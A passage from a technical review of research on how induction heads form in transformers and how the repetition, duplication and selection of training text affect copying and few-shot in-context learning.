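An untrained attention head spreads its attention over the whole context, so each relevant token contributes less to its output in a longer context. Induction heads therefore form more slowly as the context grows. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, worked out how much more slowly in a simplified two-layer transformer without MLPs. The model sees $N$ pairs of an item and a label, then one of the items again, and has to give its label.

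They proved that training can change the model's weights in only 19 independent ways, whatever the model's size. In their experiments, only three of these mattered, one for each layer of attention and one for the output. The model learned slightly faster when restricted to those three than when all its weights were free to change.

The three always develop in the same order, starting from the output:

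1. **The output.** At first, the second attention layer delivers an average of everything in the context. The right label is a small part of this average, roughly in proportion to $1/N$, so the model can lower its loss a little by using it. The time this takes grows in proportion to $N$.
2. **The second layer.** The model now benefits from attending to the right label. To find it, the second layer needs the first layer's record of which item came before each label, and that record is also diluted by a factor of about $N$. The two dilutions multiply, so the time grows with $N^2$.
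3. **The first layer.** With the rest in place, the model gains a great deal from a sharper record, and the first layer learns quickly.

The total time therefore grows with $N^2$, so doubling the number of pairs roughly quadruples it when $N$ is large. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that each update uses the entire data distribution, and that items and labels are perfectly distinct. It also assumes that the answer is always in the last pair before the query, so adding pairs does not move the answer further away. In this model, longer contexts slow learning only by adding competing candidates.

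Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, reached a similar result by another route. They began with a single attention layer that has to find the one relevant token among $T$. If each token is a vector of $d$ numbers and the relevant one appears $B$ times, the length of the plateau is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{T\sqrt{d}}{B}.$$

Doubling the sequence length doubles the plateau, and showing the relevant token twice then halves it. A shorter distance has no advantage under the formula here either, because the position of the relevant token is fixed.

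Zucchet and colleagues then trained small transformers with two attention layers to recall the partner of a token from a list of pairs, a task that calls for an induction head. The time to emergence grew with the number of pairs to the power 2.25, so twice as many pairs took almost five times as long. The exponent is close to the 2 that Muşat and colleagues derived, although Zucchet and colleagues used a standard optimiser and models with MLPs. Zucchet and colleagues suspect that the exponent is high because two layers must learn to focus at once. A larger vocabulary also delayed emergence, but by less.

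The ability emerged up to four times sooner when the token to look up was repeated in the context, and twice as fast when a few tokens were common across the whole training set. The researchers tested both on sequences without repetition, so the models had learned a general ability. But with too much repetition, the models learned shortcuts that failed on those test sequences. For example, if the query has appeared several times, a model can often succeed by giving the most frequent answer in the context, without finding the right pair.

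Muşat and colleagues suggest that bursty text might help by bringing related items closer together, which shortens the effective context, but they didn't test this. Zucchet and colleagues' result supports a simpler version, in which repetition gives the relevant token a larger share of attention before the model has learned to attend to it.

### Transplanting the circuit

Fittschen and colleagues asked how much an induction circuit helps a model that is just starting to learn a language. They trained a donor model with 127 million parameters, discarded its tokenizer, token embeddings and output layer, and used the remaining weights to initialize a new model. The new model had to learn English with a different vocabulary, and it could inherit only what was in the donor's attention heads and MLPs.

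Early in training, after 10 million words of English, the best English donor gave a new model a perplexity 45% lower than that of a model started from random weights, a difference of 0.6 nats per token. German donors lowered perplexity by 35% and Turkish donors by 37%, so most of the benefit didn't depend on knowing English. A donor trained on sequences of word classes, such as noun and verb, lowered it by 20%, and donors trained on strings of brackets from an artificial language called Shuffle-Dyck lowered it by 11%.

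The English and word-class donors had formed induction heads, but the Shuffle-Dyck donor had not. Models that started from an English donor rebuilt their induction heads in nearly the same places each time, regardless of the new vocabulary and data order, whereas models that started from the same random weights formed them in different places each time.

To find out whether the circuit was responsible for the head start, the researchers copied parts of an English donor into an otherwise random model. They also did the reverse, replacing the same parts of the donor with random weights. The circuit consisted of two previous-token heads, four induction heads and the model's whole first layer. The table gives the share of the donor's advantage that each model had after 30 million words:

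| Parts | Copied into a random model | Randomised in the donor |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 14% | 30% |
| First layer and six randomly chosen heads | 37% | 28% |
| Six circuit heads without the first layer | 15% | 59% |
| First layer and six circuit heads | 79% | 6% |

The circuit alone provided most of the advantage, and the donor had almost none left without it. With the first layer included, the copied part makes up 7.7% of the model's parameters, which is more than the word "circuit" might suggest. But the first layer can't account for the result by itself. Adding the circuit heads to it raised the share of the advantage by 65 percentage points, while adding random heads raised it by 23.

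The circuit heads depend on the first layer because its MLP adds much the same vector at every position. A previous-token head has to attend one position back whatever the tokens are, and it uses this nearly constant vector to do so. Silencing the MLP reduced one such head's attention to the previous token from 0.99 to 0.03, but when the MLP's output was replaced with its average, the head worked as well as before.

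The copied weights might still have contained some knowledge of language, so the researchers built a circuit by hand in a randomly initialised model, without copying any weights from the donor. But they did use measurements of the donor, made with random tokens, and put the heads in the same places as the donor's. The hand-built induction heads had prefix-matching scores of 0.74 to 0.81 before any training. After 30 million words, this model had a median perplexity of 70.5, compared with 70.9 for the donor and 88.4 for the model without either. The ability to copy was therefore enough on its own to produce the whole advantage of 0.22 nats per token at that stage.

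In runs of 100 million words, most of the advantage disappeared between about 15 and 30 million words, as the ordinary model formed its own induction heads. About 4% remained at the end. In runs of 300 million words, the final perplexity was 32.9 with the English donor and 33.2 without it, a difference within the noise.

By then the best Shuffle-Dyck donor was ahead, at 32.2, although it had passed on no induction heads. Its early advantage had also peaked before any of the models could copy. Something other than copying evidently gave a smaller and longer-lasting benefit, which Fittschen and colleagues don't identify. But donors trained on only a million words of English, German or Turkish made perplexity 24–51% worse after 10 and 30 million words of further training, and the researchers don't know why.

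### From early training to finished models

The transplant saves a model the time it would have spent on the plateau. Its advantage disappears because both models can copy by the end, which doesn't mean that copying has stopped being useful. To find out how much a finished model benefits from its induction heads, a researcher has to remove them, and the answer may differ from what the early results suggest.

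One reason is that the heads themselves change. Xu compared the induction heads present when the circuit first formed with those at the end of training, and only about a third of the combined set appeared in both. In OLMoE, one of the three models, the two strongest early heads had attended to the token to be copied more than 150 times as strongly as to other tokens. By the end, that ratio was at most three. One of the two now attended to the earlier occurrence of the current token, and removing it still reduced copying accuracy, so its role in the circuit had apparently changed. Other heads had stopped contributing. Xu had only one training run of each model, so what happened to any particular head may be due to chance.

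Whether induction heads persist through training depends partly on how the model grows. Kapl and colleagues studied models of up to 3 billion parameters, including some that start with a few layers and gain more during training by duplicating existing layers. Most of the strong induction heads in the finished grown models descended from heads that were already copying early in training. Removing the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores from these models raised the loss on late tokens and lowered few-shot performance more than it did in an ordinary model trained at full depth. The value of induction heads therefore depends on how a model was built, even among models of the same final depth.

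The constant token-loss difference doesn't show whether induction heads remain as important as they were when they formed. Olsson and colleagues point out that a model's loss at the 50th token keeps improving during training, so maintaining a difference of 0.4 nats probably gets harder and may require additional mechanisms. They consider their case stronger at the time of the change than at the end of training. The transplant experiment doesn't answer the question either, because Fittschen and colleagues measured only perplexity, in one small model, and didn't test it on few-shot tasks.

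## Which repetition in training text produces induction heads

A model that doesn't inherit a copying circuit learns one from training text in which the same pairs of tokens recur within a context, since copying lowers the loss only where something recurs. But repeating the same documents many times in the training set can make a model worse at copying.

### Copying and memorising as rival solutions

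By 2022, large transformers were known to learn from examples in a prompt, although nobody had trained them specifically to do so. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues tested whether the training data explained this ability. Instead of text, they used images from Omniglot, which contains 20 drawings of each of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets.

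Each training sequence showed eight characters, each followed by its label, and then a ninth character whose label the model had to predict. A character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could succeed either by memorising every character's label or by finding the same character earlier in the sequence and copying its label.

In some sequences, which the researchers called bursty, the ninth character had already appeared three times. So had a second character, so giving the most common label would not work. In the other sequences, the characters were drawn at random, and the right label was rarely there to copy. After training, the researchers tested copying with characters the model had never seen, whose labels were assigned afresh in each sequence. They tested memory separately, with familiar characters that didn't appear earlier in the sequence.

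As the share of bursty sequences grew, the models got better at using the context and worse at recalling labels from memory. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer, had the same effect, as did using varied drawings of each character. Giving each character several possible labels, but only one within any sequence, also improved the use of context. In that case, a model can't determine the right label from memory alone but can copy it from the context.

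These models mostly learned either to memorise or to copy, whereas language models do both. Chan and colleagues got both abilities in one model by making some characters much more common than others. They made the probability of the character with frequency rank $x$ proportional to $1/x^\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0$, all characters were equally common and the model relied on the context. With $\alpha = 1$, which is roughly the skew of word frequencies in natural languages, it memorised the most common characters and still used the context for new ones. Recurrent networks of the same size never did better than chance on the test of copying, so the effect depended on the transformer architecture as well as the data.

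The experiment explains why a model might learn to copy rather than memorise, but it doesn't show how much repetition a language model needs. Chan and colleagues didn't look for induction heads. Their bursty sequences also differ from ordinary text, because a character in them is always followed by the same label, while a word that recurs in ordinary text is often followed by something new.

### When induction heads form on web text

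Aoyama and colleagues studied the question in natural language. They trained their main model, a two-layer transformer with 50 million parameters, on a billion tokens from CC-100, a collection of web pages. They varied the context size and the batch size (the number of sequences in each update) and tracked the highest prefix-matching score of any head.

No induction heads formed with contexts of 4, 8 or 16 tokens. More than 95% of text chunks this short contain no repeated pair of adjacent tokens, so there was almost nothing to copy. The heads were weak at best with 32 tokens and formed clearly with 64 or more.

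The researchers defined the emergence point as the moment when the score starts to climb, which they located by fitting three straight segments to its curve. They then fitted a formula for the number of updates $U$ before that point, from the batch size $B$ and the context size $C$. Multiplying $U$ by the tokens in each update gives the number of tokens $N$:

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}, \qquad N = U B C = e^{13.26}\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38}.$$

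For a batch of 16 and a context of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Three runs with these settings took 3,200 updates on average. Training with a larger batch takes fewer updates, but each one uses more text, so the total number of tokens goes up.

The fit covers 35 models, including six Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. Model size had no detectable effect. The predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, but this overstates the formula's accuracy, because both counts include the factors $B$ and $C$, which vary enormously between models. In a stricter test, predicting the number of updates for models left out of the fit, the formula explained 77% to 93% of the variance.

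The formula comes close for a model from one other study but not for those from another. Fittschen and colleagues trained a 127-million-parameter model on about 16,000 tokens per update, and its induction heads formed between 21 and 42 million tokens into training. For that amount of text per update, the formula gives 40 to 55 million tokens with any context size from 512 to 2,048. The small models of Olsson and colleagues had windows of 8,192 tokens and read about a million tokens per update. The formula gives around 360 million tokens for these models, but their heads began to form only at about 2.5 billion. The formula probably shouldn't be extrapolated that far, since their window was four times the longest in the fit and other training settings differed too.

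The formula doesn't account for the text itself. To test the text's effect, Aoyama and colleagues sorted chunks by whether they contained a repeated pair, then varied the share of chunks with one while keeping the batch and context size fixed. With more repetition, the prefix-matching score rose more steeply and ended higher, but it didn't reliably start rising earlier. When only 30% of chunks contained a repeated pair, no induction heads emerged. So the timing seems to depend mainly on how much text the model processes per update, while repetition determines whether the heads form and how strong they become.

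Forming induction heads earlier doesn't necessarily make a better model. With training fixed at a billion tokens, larger batches made the heads form earlier, but the final loss improved only up to a batch size of 64 and then got worse. Larger batches leave fewer updates for learning everything else.

### Frequency and reliability

Counting chunks with at least one repeat treats a chunk with one repeat the same as a chunk with twenty. Aoyama and colleagues therefore split repetition into two quantities. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the context. Reliability is the share of those recurring tokens that are followed by the same token as before.

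In their example sequence, "A B C D E F A B E F", the last four tokens have all occurred before, so the frequency is 4 out of 10. The second "A" is followed by "B" again, and the second "E" by "F" again. The second "B" is followed by "E" instead of "C", and nothing follows the second "F". Two of the four recurring tokens repeat their continuation, so the reliability is 0.5.

In ordinary text, how often a word recurs doesn't determine how consistently the same word follows it. The word "the" recurs constantly but is usually followed by a different word, while "Ottoline" in the lighthouse story recurs rarely but is always followed by "Varga". Chan and colleagues raised both quantities together, since each additional appearance of a character came with the same label.

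The researchers generated artificial text so that they could vary frequency and reliability separately. They sampled sequences of 64 tokens using the statistics of which token follows which in CC-100, with the vocabulary reduced to 10,000 tokens. The first half of each sequence contained no repeats. In the second half, they set the frequency to one of ten values from 0.01 to 0.9 and the reliability to one of six values from 0.1 to 0.9. They trained a separate model for each of the 60 combinations.

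Induction heads formed in some of these models and not in others, with a fairly clean boundary between the two groups. Writing $P_A$ for frequency and $P_B$ for reliability, the researchers fitted the boundary as

$$P_B = 0.156 \times P_A^{-0.378}.$$

The fit predicts a best prefix-matching score of 0.5 along this curve. To reach this curve, about 37% of recurrences must repeat their continuation if 10% of tokens are recurrences, 89% if 1% are, and 20% if 50% are.

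Reliability matters more than frequency. According to the fit, doubling the reliability promotes induction heads as much as raising the frequency about sixfold. The total number of repeated pairs is therefore a poor predictor of whether induction heads form. Models trained with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9 formed them, but models trained with a frequency of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.1 did not, even though the number of repeated pairs was the same (the product is 0.09 in both cases). This is likely because, at a reliability of 0.1, a head that always copied would be wrong nine times out of ten.

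The boundary doesn't carry over directly to real text. Aoyama and colleagues measured frequency and reliability in several collections, and the table compares some of their averages (with GPT-2's tokenizer) with the reliability that the fitted curve would require at the same frequency:

| Text | Context size | Frequency | Reliability | Reliability required by the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-100 | 64 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
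| CC-100 | 1,024 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| FineWeb | 64 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| FineWeb | 1,024 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| The Pile | 64 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| The Pile | 1,024 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.18 |

CC-100 falls short of the curve at both context sizes, yet models trained on it at both sizes formed induction heads. One probable explanation is that the averages hide a lot of variation. In the artificial text, every token was equally likely to repeat its continuation. In real text, names and set phrases repeat reliably while common words don't, so copying after some tokens can help a model even if copying after all of them would hurt it. Some passages are also far more repetitive than others. The grid is good evidence that both quantities matter and that reliability matters more, but it doesn't give a threshold for choosing real training text.

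The tokenizer also affects these figures, because splitting a word into pieces creates token pairs that recur whenever the word does. In 64-token chunks of CC-100, the reliability is 0.06 with Llama 3's tokenizer, which has about 128,000 tokens, and 0.09 with T5's, which has about 32,000.

### Whether the next token has to depend on the current one

In the artificial text, as in natural language, each token also affected which token was likely to come next. Aoyama and colleagues call this local dependency and tested whether induction heads need it. They built nine random processes for generating text, some with local dependency and some without. The processes also differed in how much token frequencies varied, and in whether the tokens fell into categories whose members behave alike, as nouns and verbs do. They then imposed various levels of repetition on the text from each process.

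Induction heads always formed when the text had local dependency and the frequency and reliability of repetition were both 0.9. They never formed when both were 0.1. Categories and uneven token frequencies made a difference only near the boundary between forming and not forming. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, heads formed only in text that had local dependency, categories and the skewed word frequencies of natural language. This fits Chan and colleagues' finding that skewed data can help, but here skew mattered much less than repetition.

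When the training text had no local dependency, no head achieved a high prefix-matching score, even with the most repetitive text. But some heads in these models raised the score of the token to be copied, and the models could complete repeated pairs. This makes some sense, because imposing repetition on a text creates a dependence between neighbouring tokens within each context, even if the underlying process has none. The researchers can't explain why the models copied without the usual attention pattern, but the mechanism could differ from the ordinary induction circuit.

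### Repetition over short and long distances

All 60 models in the grid had contexts of 64 tokens, so no repeat was more than 63 tokens away. Repetition over short distances is therefore enough to produce induction heads. The same holds for real web text, as the runs with a batch of 16 show (averages of three runs for each context size):

| Context size | Updates before emergence | Tokens read before emergence |
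|---|---|---|
| 64 | 20,300 | 21 million |
| 256 | 6,700 | 28 million |
| 1,024 | 3,200 | 53 million |
| 2,048 | 2,900 | 94 million |

A model that could look back at most 64 tokens formed induction heads after training on less than half as much text as one that could look back 1,024. Models limited to 16 tokens or fewer did not form them, but such short contexts also contain hardly any repeated pairs. Aoyama and colleagues found that the heads also disappeared when repetition was scarce, even at a fixed context size. A lack of repeats can therefore explain the failure without models needing some minimum distance.

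Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads form earlier when contexts are longer, while Zucchet and colleagues and Muşat and colleagues found that they form later. The table also helps explain this difference, part of which comes from whether training time is measured in updates or tokens. In the web-text runs, longer contexts made induction heads form after fewer updates but more tokens.

The tasks also differ. In ordinary language modelling, a longer context puts more text into every update, which brings more repeated pairs and higher reliability, but also more distractors competing for attention. In the recall task of Zucchet and colleagues, a longer list of pairs makes the search harder without giving the model more repeats to learn from, which isolates the harm done by distractors.

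The benefits of a longer context seem to run out. Going from 64 to 256 tokens cut the number of updates by two thirds, but going from 1,024 to 2,048 cut it by only about a tenth, whereas the fitted formula predicts a third. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that distractors eventually outweigh the benefits. In some of their runs with longer contexts, the heads do seem to appear later again, but they say it's unclear whether distractors are the cause or whether the reversal would occur in other settings. If they are right, the formula describes only the range in which longer contexts still help.

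None of these experiments increased the distance between repeats while holding their frequency and reliability constant, so none directly tested whether distance has its own effect. Distance could still affect what the heads can do once they form. Heads that learned from repeats a few dozen tokens apart might copy poorly across thousands of tokens, since even ordinary models get worse at copying as the gap grows.

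Because short-range repetition is enough, stronger copying after training on text selected for its dependence on distant context would not show that distance mattered.

### Tracing an induction head to its training text

Experiments on artificial or filtered text show what kind of repetition can produce induction heads. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* instead starts with an induction head in a model trained on ordinary data and works back to the text that contributed most to it.

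The method relies on influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if training gave slightly more weight to one sample. The influence of a training sample $z$ on some measured ability $f$ is

$$I(z) = -\nabla f^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z),$$

where $\nabla L(z)$ is the gradient of the loss on the sample, $\nabla f$ is the gradient of the ability, and $H$ describes the curvature of the loss. Training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss on $z$. If that step would also improve $f$, the influence is positive.

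Earlier work mostly applied this formula to a whole model's behaviour, but here the researchers restricted it to the weights of a single attention head. For an induction head, $f$ was the head's direct effect on the score of the correct token in sequences of repeated random tokens. The restricted calculation takes much less computation and ties the result to one mechanism, but it misses indirect effects. For example, a sample that improves the previous-token head may also help the induction head that depends on it, but the induction head's score doesn't include this contribution.

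The researchers scored 0.8 to 1.2 million samples from the period when the heads emerge, for each of four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. An influence score is only an estimate, so they retrained the models, changing about a tenth of the samples but keeping the data order and random seeds the same. Leaving out the highest-scoring samples delayed or weakened the induction heads, and adding extra copies of them made the heads form sooner. Leaving out or duplicating the same number of random samples had almost no effect.

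Many of the highest-ranked samples would look like rubbish to a human reader. One is a settings file in XML, a format for structured data, which gives each colour in a terminal program a long string of nearly identical encoded characters. Others include LaTeX (the code behind many scientific papers), program code, database rows and the meaningless string "Aczg" repeated many times. In such text, a recurring token is usually followed by the same token as before, so the text has the high reliability that Aoyama and colleagues found important.

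Samples selected for one induction head also helped the model's other induction heads, but had only about a tenth as much influence on other kinds of heads. The top tenth of samples accounted for up to half of the total positive influence, so the influence is concentrated but not confined to a few documents.

As a control, the researchers took the repeated pairs and triples of tokens from the top samples and inserted them into other training data, also matching the type of text and how predictable it was. This had less effect than the top samples themselves, so influential text has some property beyond these repeated tokens, though the control doesn't identify it. That property may be repeated templates with changing contents, which were more common among the highest-ranked samples in two larger models, OLMo-2 with one and seven billion parameters. Examples include tables of months and numbers,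 lists of search phrases, and lists of episodes that differ only in the last digit. The researchers didn't retrain these larger models, so this evidence is only suggestive.

One experiment tested whether artificial templates work. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, extracted about 900 patterns from the top 2,000 samples of the smallest Pythia model and wrote programs to generate new text from them. Adding this text raised the induction score by 10–16% at the end of the period studied, for example from 0.43 to 0.49 in the smallest model. The same patterns worked in the three larger models, and in the one with 160 million parameters they did better than patterns extracted from its own top samples. The additions did no detectable harm to general language modelling or to recall of facts.

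In small amounts, the generated text was more effective than the natural samples it imitated. At 100,000 samples the natural text was better, presumably because 900 patterns don't offer enough variety.

However, the models had induction heads of similar strength by the end of training, whether the researchers removed influential samples or added more. At this scale, the choice of text affected how quickly the heads formed, but not whether they formed. This is compatible with the finding that models trained on text with too little repetition never form them. Deleting a tenth of the samples still leaves many repeated pairs, whereas Aoyama and colleagues could make repetition scarce throughout the text.

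The same reasoning helps explain why the heads kept developing with 95% of samples hidden. A Pythia update normally contains 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so the remaining 5% still provides about 100,000 tokens per update. That is six times as many as in the runs with a batch of 16 and a context of 1,024, which formed induction heads without difficulty.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* also reports that the token-loss difference rose and fell with the strength of the induction heads. The researchers take this as causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning, but the result is evidence only about the token-loss difference, not about performance on few-shot tasks.

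### Repeating whole documents

Training sets often contain many copies of the same document, either by accident or because developers repeat good text deliberately. This duplication normally doesn't help a model learn to copy from context, because the copies fall in different contexts and the first is unavailable when the model processes the second. The model can benefit from the repetition only by storing the document in its weights.

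Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, tested how repeated training text affects copying. They trained models on 100 billion tokens of mostly unique text, with a small subset repeated many times. They expressed the damage as a loss of effective size, meaning how much smaller a model trained only on unique text could be and still do equally well.

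In one case, a model with 800 million parameters performed about as well as one half its size when a tenth of its training tokens came from a subset it saw 100 times, although the other 90% of its training text was unique. The repetition hurt copying more than general performance. The researchers measured copying by giving the models the first paragraph of Harry Potter 11 times in a row. With only 3% repeated data, at the most harmful number of repetitions, the models' effective size fell by a factor of up to 3 on this test but by no more than 1.15 on ordinary text.

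The most harmful number of repetitions was neither the smallest nor the largest. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that a model can't memorise a large subset it sees only a few times, and that memorising a tiny one takes up little of its capacity. In between, the model can memorise the subset but has to give up a lot of capacity to do so. Rough figures show why training would favour this. Suppose the 800-million-parameter model has a loss of 2.0 nats on ordinary text and one half its size has 2.2. If the larger model memorises the repeated tenth perfectly and drops to the level of the smaller one on everything else, its average training loss is

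$$0.9 \times 2.2 + 0.1 \times 0 = 1.98,$$

which is slightly lower than 2.0. The training objective rewards the exchange, even though the model gets worse at everything it hasn't memorised.

A two-layer model trained on unique text gave a probability of 92% to "ley", the final piece of the second "Dursley" in the Harry Potter paragraph, while one trained with 10% repeated data gave it 10%. In the worst case, with half the training data repeated, a two-layer model's loss on the paragraph didn't fall at all as the model read more copies of the paragraph.

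The evidence that this happens through induction heads is less complete. Prefix-matching scores fell more than general performance when a small share of the data was repeated, but not at every share. At 3% repeated data, the average fall was equivalent to a 32% reduction in model size. In one two-layer model, a simpler kind of copying head seems to have replaced the induction head. The researchers also checked whether the induction heads in a two-layer model had weakened or whether other heads were interfering with them, and found no clear evidence for either.

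These results are consistent with the finding that duplicating influential samples makes induction heads form sooner. Those samples contained a lot of repetition within each context, and a few extra copies aren't enough for a model to memorise them. Hernandez and colleagues found little damage when data appeared only a few times. Repetition across documents isn't always harmful either. Zucchet and colleagues found that attention developed faster when a few tokens were common throughout the training set.

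*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) does not measure copying, but it reports that the harm from repeating documents grows faster than the number of repetitions and is larger for bigger models and smaller sets of unique text. The model still learns something from repeated tokens, but each further pass adds to the harm from overfitting. Removing duplicate documents avoids this harm and keeps the names, phrases and templates that recur within a single document, from which induction heads develop.

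## Which training documents strengthen few-shot learning

Text with reliable repetition produces induction heads, but it may not be what makes a model better at few-shot tasks. Researchers have looked for the text that does by starting from few-shot accuracy and working backwards. Han and colleagues searched a model's training data for the passages that helped few-shot accuracy most, and their study is the source of the claim that difficult long-range context encourages in-context learning. Others have corrupted a pattern in the training text or changed which documents appear together in a context.

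### Searching by gradient

Han and colleagues worked with the 6.7-billion-parameter version of OPT and 2.5 million passages from its training data, each 2,048 tokens long. These 5 billion tokens are about 3% of the full training set. For each passage $w$, they computed the gradient of the model's ordinary next-token loss, a list showing how fast the loss would change with each of the model's weights. They compared it with the gradient of the loss on the answers to few-shot prompts for one task:

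$$\text{score}(w) = \cos\bigl(\nabla L(w),\, \nabla L_{\text{few}}\bigr).$$

A passage scores highly if a training step on it would also lower the loss on the few-shot prompts. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* uses the same reasoning for its influence scores but also corrects for curvature. The cosine ignores the lengths of the gradients, so a passage doesn't rank highly just because its gradient is large.

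The search ran for up to five rounds. In each round, the researchers took the 400 highest-scoring passages, trained the original model on everything selected so far, and used the trained model to recompute the few-shot gradient for the next round. This gave fewer than 2,000 passages for each task. With 16 passages per update, training on all of them once took at most 125 updates. The search took about a week on 32 graphics processors for each task. To save time, the researchers computed one gradient for every four passages, so some passages may have been selected because of the others in their group.

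### Gains from 125 updates

There were six classification tasks, and each prompt contained four examples of every class. For comparison, Han and colleagues trained the same model on equal amounts of randomly chosen text. The table gives accuracy in percent when the text was selected for the same task:

| Task | Examples in prompt, random text | Examples in prompt, selected text | No examples, original model | No examples, selected text |
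|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMS Spam (is a text message spam?) | 46.6 | 64.7 | 44.4 | 43.8 |
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 75.9 | 83.2 | 46.8 | 46.8 |
| Story Cloze (does a story's ending fit?) | 65.3 | 67.5 | 50.4 | 51.4 |
| AG News (what is the topic?) | 73.8 | 75.4 | 46.1 | 44.1 |
| Sentiment 140 (is a tweet positive?) | 66.0 | 66.7 | 55.8 | 54.9 |
| TweetQA (is an answer correct?) | 61.3 | 61.3 | 50.4 | 50.3 |

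On the first four tasks, the selected text beat random text by more than one standard deviation of the random runs. On Sentiment 140 and TweetQA, selecting the text made no real difference. The comparison slightly favours the selected text, because the researchers report its best result from the five rounds but report random text's average over five draws.

The last two columns are a control. If the selected text had only taught the model more about spam or film reviews, accuracy without examples in the prompt should also have risen. It hardly changed, so the benefit seems specific to prompts with examples.

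The large gain on SMS Spam is hard to interpret. With examples in the prompt, the original model was right 45.1% of the time, barely more often than without them. The selected text may have taught the model to use the examples, or it may have corrected a bias towards one of the two answers that appears only when the prompt includes examples. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations.

Text selected for one task often helped with others. The passages chosen for AG News raised accuracy on SMS Spam to 59.2%, and for five of the six tasks, the selected text beat random text on at least three tasks. But the passages chosen for SMS Spam, which gave the largest gain, did worse than random text on SST-2, AG News and Sentiment 140. A general ability to learn from examples should have helped on those tasks too, so part of the gain was probably specific to the task.

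### What the selected passages have in common

Han and colleagues compared the selected passages with random ones in three ways, starting with subject matter because two accounts of few-shot learning differ on how much it should matter. The useful training text should resemble the task if examples help by triggering what the model has already learned about a subject, but the subject shouldn't matter much if they help by giving the model something to copy from.

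On an automatic measure of similarity between collections of text, the selected text and random text did not differ significantly in their similarity to the task for five tasks. For SST-2, the selected text was less similar to the task than random text was. One passage selected for SMS Spam is a news item about a Samsung virtual-reality headset. These findings count against the first account, though many abilities other than copying are also independent of subject.

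The selected passages also contained more rare tokens. To measure this, the researchers ranked the tokens in each passage by frequency and fitted a line to the logarithm of frequency against the logarithm of rank. The steepness of the line is Zipf's coefficient, and a lower value means that common tokens make up less of the text. The coefficient was significantly lower in the selected passages for all six tasks.

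Chan and colleagues found that many rare classes encourage models to use the context, and this result looks like the counterpart in real text. However, Zipf's coefficient doesn't measure repetition. It is zero whether every token in a passage occurs once or every token occurs ten times, even though the first passage has nothing to copy and the second is almost entirely repeats.

Theory suggests that rarity can also have a drawback. In *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, Azizian and Hasan (2025) modelled training data as a mixture of tasks. Giving more weight to unusual tasks helped a model identify the right task from its context, especially when the test tasks differed from those in training, but it made generalisation worse when training data were limited. They tested this on numerical sequences, and their rare items are tasks rather than tokens, so their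 result is only analogous to Han and colleagues' finding.

The third comparison was of information gain, the drop in loss when the average context is extended from 128 tokens to 256, 512 or 1,024. For every task, the gain was smaller on the selected passages than on random ones. This was unexpected, because methods that choose training documents for their dependence on distant context usually select for high gain.

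### Why longer context helped less

Han and colleagues' explanation is that the selected passages contain distractors. If they are right, the passages share this feature with few-shot prompts. A few-shot prompt mixes examples of several classes, and only some of them resemble the new input.

The other explanation is that the distant text is simply irrelevant, in which case nearly every token's gain from it should be close to zero. Distractors should instead produce large gains for some tokens and losses for others, which would partly cancel in the average.

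Irrelevant text is a serious possibility because developers usually join training documents end to end and cut the result into pieces of fixed length, so a piece may start in one document and end in another. Fewer than 5% of the documents in Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, are longer than 2,000 tokens. The selected passages might just contain more short documents than random passages do. That would lower the gain, and a series of short, separate texts also looks a little like a few-shot prompt. Counting the documents in each passage would test this.

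The useful repetition might also be nearby. In the Samsung passage, "VR", "Odyssey" and "AMOLED" each occur several times within one paragraph, and Han and colleagues suggest that a model could learn to copy from text like this. If a rare word recurs after 60 tokens, a 128-token context often includes its earlier occurrence, in which case a longer context adds nothing. Such a passage would have a low gain from distant text but still give the model plenty of practice in copying. This fits the finding that induction heads can form with contexts of only 64 tokens. But Han and colleagues offer only one illustrative passage as evidence, and they say such patterns are sparse and hard to find by reading.

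A more direct test of whether distractors teach relevance comes from fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task. Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrast Matters*, fine-tuned four models of one to eight billion parameters on prompts with worked examples, mainly for translation. They varied how closely the examples resembled the new input:

- With randomly chosen examples, the models gradually stopped using the examples at all. When a closely related example was available, they did worse than models fine-tuned without examples.
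- With only similar examples, the models learned less of the task itself and became somewhat more likely to copy an answer whether or not it was relevant.
- With a mixture, including prompts with one similar example among random ones, they kept the ability to use examples and copied less blindly.

Distractors therefore helped only when the context sometimes contained something relevant. If the same holds for ordinary training text, Han and colleagues' explanation could be right for passages that mix useful and misleading content but not for passages whose distant text is merely irrelevant. Their average gain doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

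They acknowledge other limits of their analysis. They showed that the selected text improves few-shot accuracy, but their evidence that rare tokens or low gain are the reason is only correlational. To show that either trait is the cause, they would have to choose text by that trait alone and train on it. They also studied only classification, where the answer comes from a short list of labels.

Finally, Han and colleagues judged each passage by its usefulness to a finished model, OPT, which had presumably formed its induction heads long before their search began. Text that this model no longer needs may have been essential earlier. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) reports an experiment in which timing mattered. A model normally formed induction heads at about step 7,000. Giving extra weight during the right period to tokens that call for induction brought this forward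 to as early as step 5,000. When the extra weight came too early, the heads formed later than normal or never became stable.

### Parallel structures

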